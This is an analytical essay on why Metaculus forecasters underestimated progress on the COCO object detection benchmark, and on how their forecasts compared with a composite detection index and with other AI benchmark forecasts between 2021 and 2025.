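The simplest explanation for the three low forecasts is that forecasters stayed too close to the existing record. This fits the June 2021 question very well, the January 2022 question fairly well and the February 2023 question only loosely. It is less clear whether Metaculus forecasters underestimate progress on AI benchmarks in general. The tournament's other benchmark questions are weak evidence that they do, but the forecasts for a broader index of object detection were about right.

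### Staying close to the record

Prieto wrote short notes on the tournament's biggest misses. On the June 2021 question, he said that forecasters had expected roughly no change, although the new record did not look like a big jump on a chart covering several years. He couldn't tell why they were so confident, because nobody had left a comment. He had no explanation for the January 2022 miss either.

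A crude trend line supports him. The highest 2019 score on the archived leaderboard is 53.3, and by 13 December 2020 the record was 57.3, a rise of 4 points in about a year. The table extends the record from December 2020 at that rate. It also shows a slower rate of 3 points a year, because the 4-point figure ends just after the record jumped.

| Target date | Median forecast at close | Trend of 3 points a year | Trend of 4 points a year | Answer |
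|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | 57.4 | 58.8 | 59.3 | 58.7 |
| January 2022 | 58.9 | 60.6 | 61.6 | 63.3 |
| February 2023 | 63.5 | 63.8 | 66.0 | 65.4 |

Extending either trend would have been more accurate than the crowd's median on all three questions, though only barely for February 2023 with the trend of 3 points a year. Hindsight makes it easy to choose a good method, but extending a trend is about the first thing a forecaster would try.

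Forecasters had good reason to put some probability on no change. New records came in six bursts between the Copy-Paste paper of December 2020 and November 2022, or about one every four months. If bursts arrived at random at that rate, there would be a 35% chance of none in the four months between the first question's close and its target date, and a 7% chance of none in the ten months for the second. Forecasters put about 75% on a rise of 0.3 points or less for the first question and about 25% for the second. They could not have known the exact rate in advance, but those probabilities would make sense only if they expected a much slower one.

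Forecasts were also low elsewhere in the June 2021 round. On PASCAL-Context, a benchmark for labelling every pixel of a scene, the middle half of the forecast ran from 58.94 to 59.01, and the actual score was 60.50. Prieto thought forecasters had moved towards the current record as weeks passed without a new result. He suspected something similar had happened on an index of image classification, where the first forecasts were close to the actual value and later ones fell.

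A few weeks without a new record should lower a forecast a little, because less time is left to set one. Such a short gap is much weaker evidence about whether the next big paper is on its way, particularly when researchers time their papers for conferences.

Forecasts that stayed near the current record scored badly on COCO but very well on two language benchmarks in the same round, WikiText-103 and WikiSQL. The answers to those two questions were almost exactly what forecasters had predicted, and the log scores were about 5.9. The round's 11 benchmark questions averaged 1.1, better than the tournament as a whole. Without those two, the average was about zero, the same as a uniform guess.

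Forecasters may instead have believed that COCO scores were levelling off, as the AI Index suggested about some vision benchmarks in March 2021. That belief would produce much the same forecasts as anchoring, which means staying too close to a number already in mind. Comments could have shown which explanation was right, but there were hardly any.

### New results after the close

Forecasting on the first two questions closed before the Swin paper appeared, and on the third it closed afterwards. The timing trivially explains the whole error for June 2021, because the question resolved to Swin-L's score. But it does little to excuse the error, since forecasts are supposed to allow for papers that do not exist yet.

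For January 2022, the missing paper explains only part of the error. If forecasters had known about Swin-L's 58.7 and still expected a further rise of 1.6 points, their median would have been 60.3, which is 3 points too low instead of 4.4. Forecasters on the February 2023 question knew about Swin, but their median was still 1.9 points too low.

The third forecast was better in most respects, but it is unclear how much of that was due to Swin. The question also had a target date more than a year later, which encourages people to think about trends, and its title explicitly allowed all models. Isolating the paper's effect would require forecasts for the same target date from just before and just after it came out. Only the third COCO question was open both before and after Swin came out, and its surviving figures are from when it closed.

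### Small crowds and little effort

There is good reason to suspect that forecasters did not try very hard on the COCO questions. Anyone who wanted a prize had to answer every question in a round, and COCO was apparently not a popular choice. Among the resolved questions in Prieto's data, it had the fewest forecasters in both the June 2021 and January 2022 rounds. The 35 people on the June question made only 83 forecasts, so many of them probably updated rarely, if at all. The two COCO questions also have the worst log scores of all the tournament's resolved benchmark questions.

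The duplicate COCO question that Metaculus cancelled is another hint. Its median forecast was 56.1 when the record was already 57.3, and a record cannot fall. Some forecasters may not have looked up the record. Or they may have been counting only detectors trained without extra images, for which the best score was about 56.0. In that case they were again predicting almost no change.

But low effort does not explain why the forecasts were too low rather than too high. The number of forecasters also doesn't seem to matter much. Prieto found no correlation between a question's log score and its number of forecasters or forecasts, although he noted that adding people to a crowd of 25 to 100 may help little. The detection index for January 2022 had 35 forecasters and 103 forecasts, only slightly more than COCO's 30 and 96. It scored 0.68, while COCO scored −2.17.

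The choice of forecasters could matter more than their number. In late 2019 and early 2020, Metaculus ran a separate set of AI questions for a mix of its top forecasters and AI safety experts. These forecasters scored an average of 1.77 on the 11 numerical questions that had resolved, compared with 0.70 in the prize tournament, and Prieto found no sign of bias. But the questions were different and may have been easier.

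### The tournament as a whole

If forecasters were generally too cautious about AI benchmarks, they should have underestimated progress on other questions besides COCO. Prieto checked the 69 of the tournament's 111 questions that had resolved unambiguously by June 2023. For each, he calculated the percentile at which the outcome fell in the forecast distribution when the question closed. He reversed the percentile where a lower number meant faster progress, so that a high percentile always meant faster progress than expected. If the forecasts were well calibrated, the percentiles should be spread evenly between 0 and 100%. Across all 69 questions, they did not differ significantly from an even spread in a statistical test.

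This turned out to hide errors in opposite directions. Counting the questions in his spreadsheet by category gives the following.

| Category | Questions | Outcome percentile above 50% | Mean outcome percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | 32 | 22 | 63% |
| Economic indicators | 10 | 3 | 37% |
| Computing power | 10 | 2 | 24% |
| New research papers | 17 | 2 | 23% |

Benchmark scores improved faster than forecasters expected, while computing power and the number of papers grew more slowly than they expected. Prieto found that the economic forecasts were also slightly too high, but not by a statistically significant amount. He suggested that AI might be advancing surprisingly quickly on well-defined tests while attention and practical effects lag behind. But he was sceptical of this reading because some of the other measures have little to do with AI progress. For instance, many of the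 supercomputers in the questions on computing power mostly run numerical simulations.

The answer was above the median forecast on 22 of the 32 benchmark questions. If the questions were independent and each answer were equally likely to fall on either side of the median, 22 or more would be above it about 2.5% of the time. But the questions cover only 13 benchmarks and indexes, most of them at two or three dates, so they are weaker evidence of bias than 32 independent questions would be. The average percentile is above 50% for nine of the 13. If each average were equally likely to fall on either side of 50%, nine or more would be above it about 13% of the time.

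COCO has the same problem because the record never falls, so any gain before the first target date also counts towards the later ones. Swin-L's 1.4-point improvement was the entire gain on the June 2021 question and almost a quarter of the gain on the January 2022 question. About two thirds of the gain on the February 2023 question had happened by January 2022. The rounds probably also shared forecasters, since one prize was for performance across all three.

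All three COCO answers fell at or above the 78th percentile of their forecast distributions. For a calibrated forecaster, the chance of this is between about 1%, if the questions were independent, and 22%, if they always moved together. Because all three questions tracked the same leaderboard, the three low medians should count as roughly one or two independent misses rather than three.

The benchmark forecasts also became less biased as the horizon grew. On average, outcomes landed at the 77th percentile of the forecasts for June 2021, the 65th for January 2022 and the 47th for February 2023. COCO's percentile also fell from each date to the next. If forecasters had simply been pessimistic about AI, they should have underestimated two years of progress at least as badly as four months. The pattern fits anchoring better than pessimism, although part of the drop in the average comes from a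 few benchmarks, such as WikiSQL, whose records hardly moved.

Prieto found no relationship between forecast horizon and log score, but log scores do not distinguish forecasts that are too high from ones that are too low. His estimate was also imprecise. The 95% interval ran from −0.002 to 0.002 per day, so over the 551 extra days of the February 2023 COCO question, the log score could rise or fall by 1.1, which is more than the tournament's average score of 0.701.

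Metaculus averaged 2.17 on all its resolved numerical questions, so these forecasts were clearly worse than usual for the site. Prieto thought the questions might be inherently harder, or that forecasters might have put less or poorer work into them despite the prize money.

### The detection index

The best evidence against a general bias comes from the same tournament. Metaculus' *What will the value of the herein defined Object Detection Performance Index* (2020) asked about a composite measure Metaculus had defined for the contest. Later questions asked for the measure's value on roughly the same dates as the other two COCO questions.

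| Target date | Forecasters | Middle half of forecast | Median | Answer | Outcome percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | 54 | 119.7–125.8 | 122.3 | 121.8 | 51% |
| January 2022 | 35 | 123.6–130.4 | 127.0 | 125.8 | 41% |
| February 2023 | 34 | 129.1–140.2 | 134.3 | 135.3 | 55% |

All three answers were close to the median, and two were slightly below it. The 51% for June 2021 should be a little under 50%, since the answer was lower than the median. For January 2022, Metaculus gives the result as 124.32, while the table uses the 125.77 in Prieto's data. At 124.32, the outcome percentile would be about 30%, so forecasters would have overestimated progress by more than the table shows.

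The community prediction also did better on the index. Its baseline score there for June 2021 was 17.8, according to Metaculus, compared with −8.2 for COCO in the same round.

This makes it unlikely that the tournament's forecasters were pessimistic about object detection. The form of the question probably mattered more. A COCO forecaster could see the current record and stay near it, whereas someone forecasting a composite is more likely to think about growth. Combining several results should also reduce the effect of a single paper appearing a day early or late. However, different people may have answered the two sets of questions, particularly in the first round.

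One index question, about the value on 14 December 2026, was still unresolved in early December 2026. Metaculus has scheduled its resolution for the 13th. The 38 forecasters could update their forecasts until March 2025. Their median forecast was 188, and the middle half of the forecasts ranged from 162 to 220.

The median of 188 looks high. The index rose by about 0.67 points a month between June 2021 and February 2023, and at that pace it would reach about 166. Reaching 188 would require 1.1 points a month, but the COCO record has hardly moved since early 2023. If the rest of the index has also slowed, the answer will be below the lower quartile, and the crowd will have overestimated progress. Forecasters also expected rapid growth on the companion question, Metaculus' *What will the value of the herein defined Image Classification Performance Index* (2020), with a median of 204 for the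 same date. That index stood at 129 in February 2023.

### A lasting bias or a run of bad luck

Five days after Prieto's analysis appeared, Mühlbacher, the Metaculus researcher, asked Prieto how much of the benchmark result was a statistical artefact. He wanted to know how likely Metaculus was to underestimate progress again on a similar number of new questions.

Prieto replied that he was about 80% confident that Metaculus forecasters had underestimated benchmark progress so far, but he would not assume that they would keep doing so. They might have learned from the experience, as he had, or progress might slow. He put less weight on errors in the other categories. The biggest misses on computing power came from a temporary rise in the price of graphics cards, which he attributed to pandemic shortages and demand from cryptocurrency miners.

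Mühlbacher also objected to the comparison with Metaculus' site-wide average of 2.17. Many of the AI questions closed more than a year before they resolved, which is unusual on Metaculus, so forecasters had to make their final predictions much further in advance. He preferred scores averaged over the whole time a question was open. Prieto agreed that this could be an important caveat.

The COCO forecasts still scored poorly. The one with the shortest horizon had the lowest log score, and the two time-averaged baseline scores were also negative.

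A week later Mühlbacher announced a Metaculus question on whether the community would keep underestimating AI benchmarks. He pointed out that forecasters might now overreact to Prieto's findings and overestimate instead.

*An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions*, from July 2021, included questions about when various AI events would happen. Forecasters had given five of these events at least a 75% chance of happening by then, but only two had happened. This is weak evidence that forecasters expected progress too soon, and it was unclear whether one of the other three should have counted. Metaculus's own review, *Exploring Metaculus's AI track record*, found that the results of 64 yes-or-no questions were compatible with good calibration, but too few to establish it.

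Hypermind ran a parallel contest with a separate group of forecasters, which would have been a useful check. ActuIA reported that Hypermind planned to publish its combined forecasts in April 2021, but no COCO forecasts from the contest are available, and Prieto analysed only the Metaculus forecasts.

In a different contest, Hypermind forecasters badly underestimated progress on MATH (competition mathematics problems) and MMLU (multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects). The first results were far into the upper tail of their forecasts. When the June 2023 results for the same benchmarks arrived, however, *AI forecasting two years in* judged the Metaculus forecasts well calibrated, so Metaculus forecasters apparently did not have a persistent tendency to forecast too low.

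More recent forecasts have also missed in both directions. Epoch AI, a research organisation, reviewed the predictions that 421 people made for the end of 2025. Their median was almost exactly right on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems (40% predicted, 40.7% actual), and too high on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified (88% predicted, 80.9% actual). It was 20 points too low on Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark. Most of these forecasters expected AI to advance quickly, so their results are weak evidence of what a typical Metaculus crowd would have predicted.
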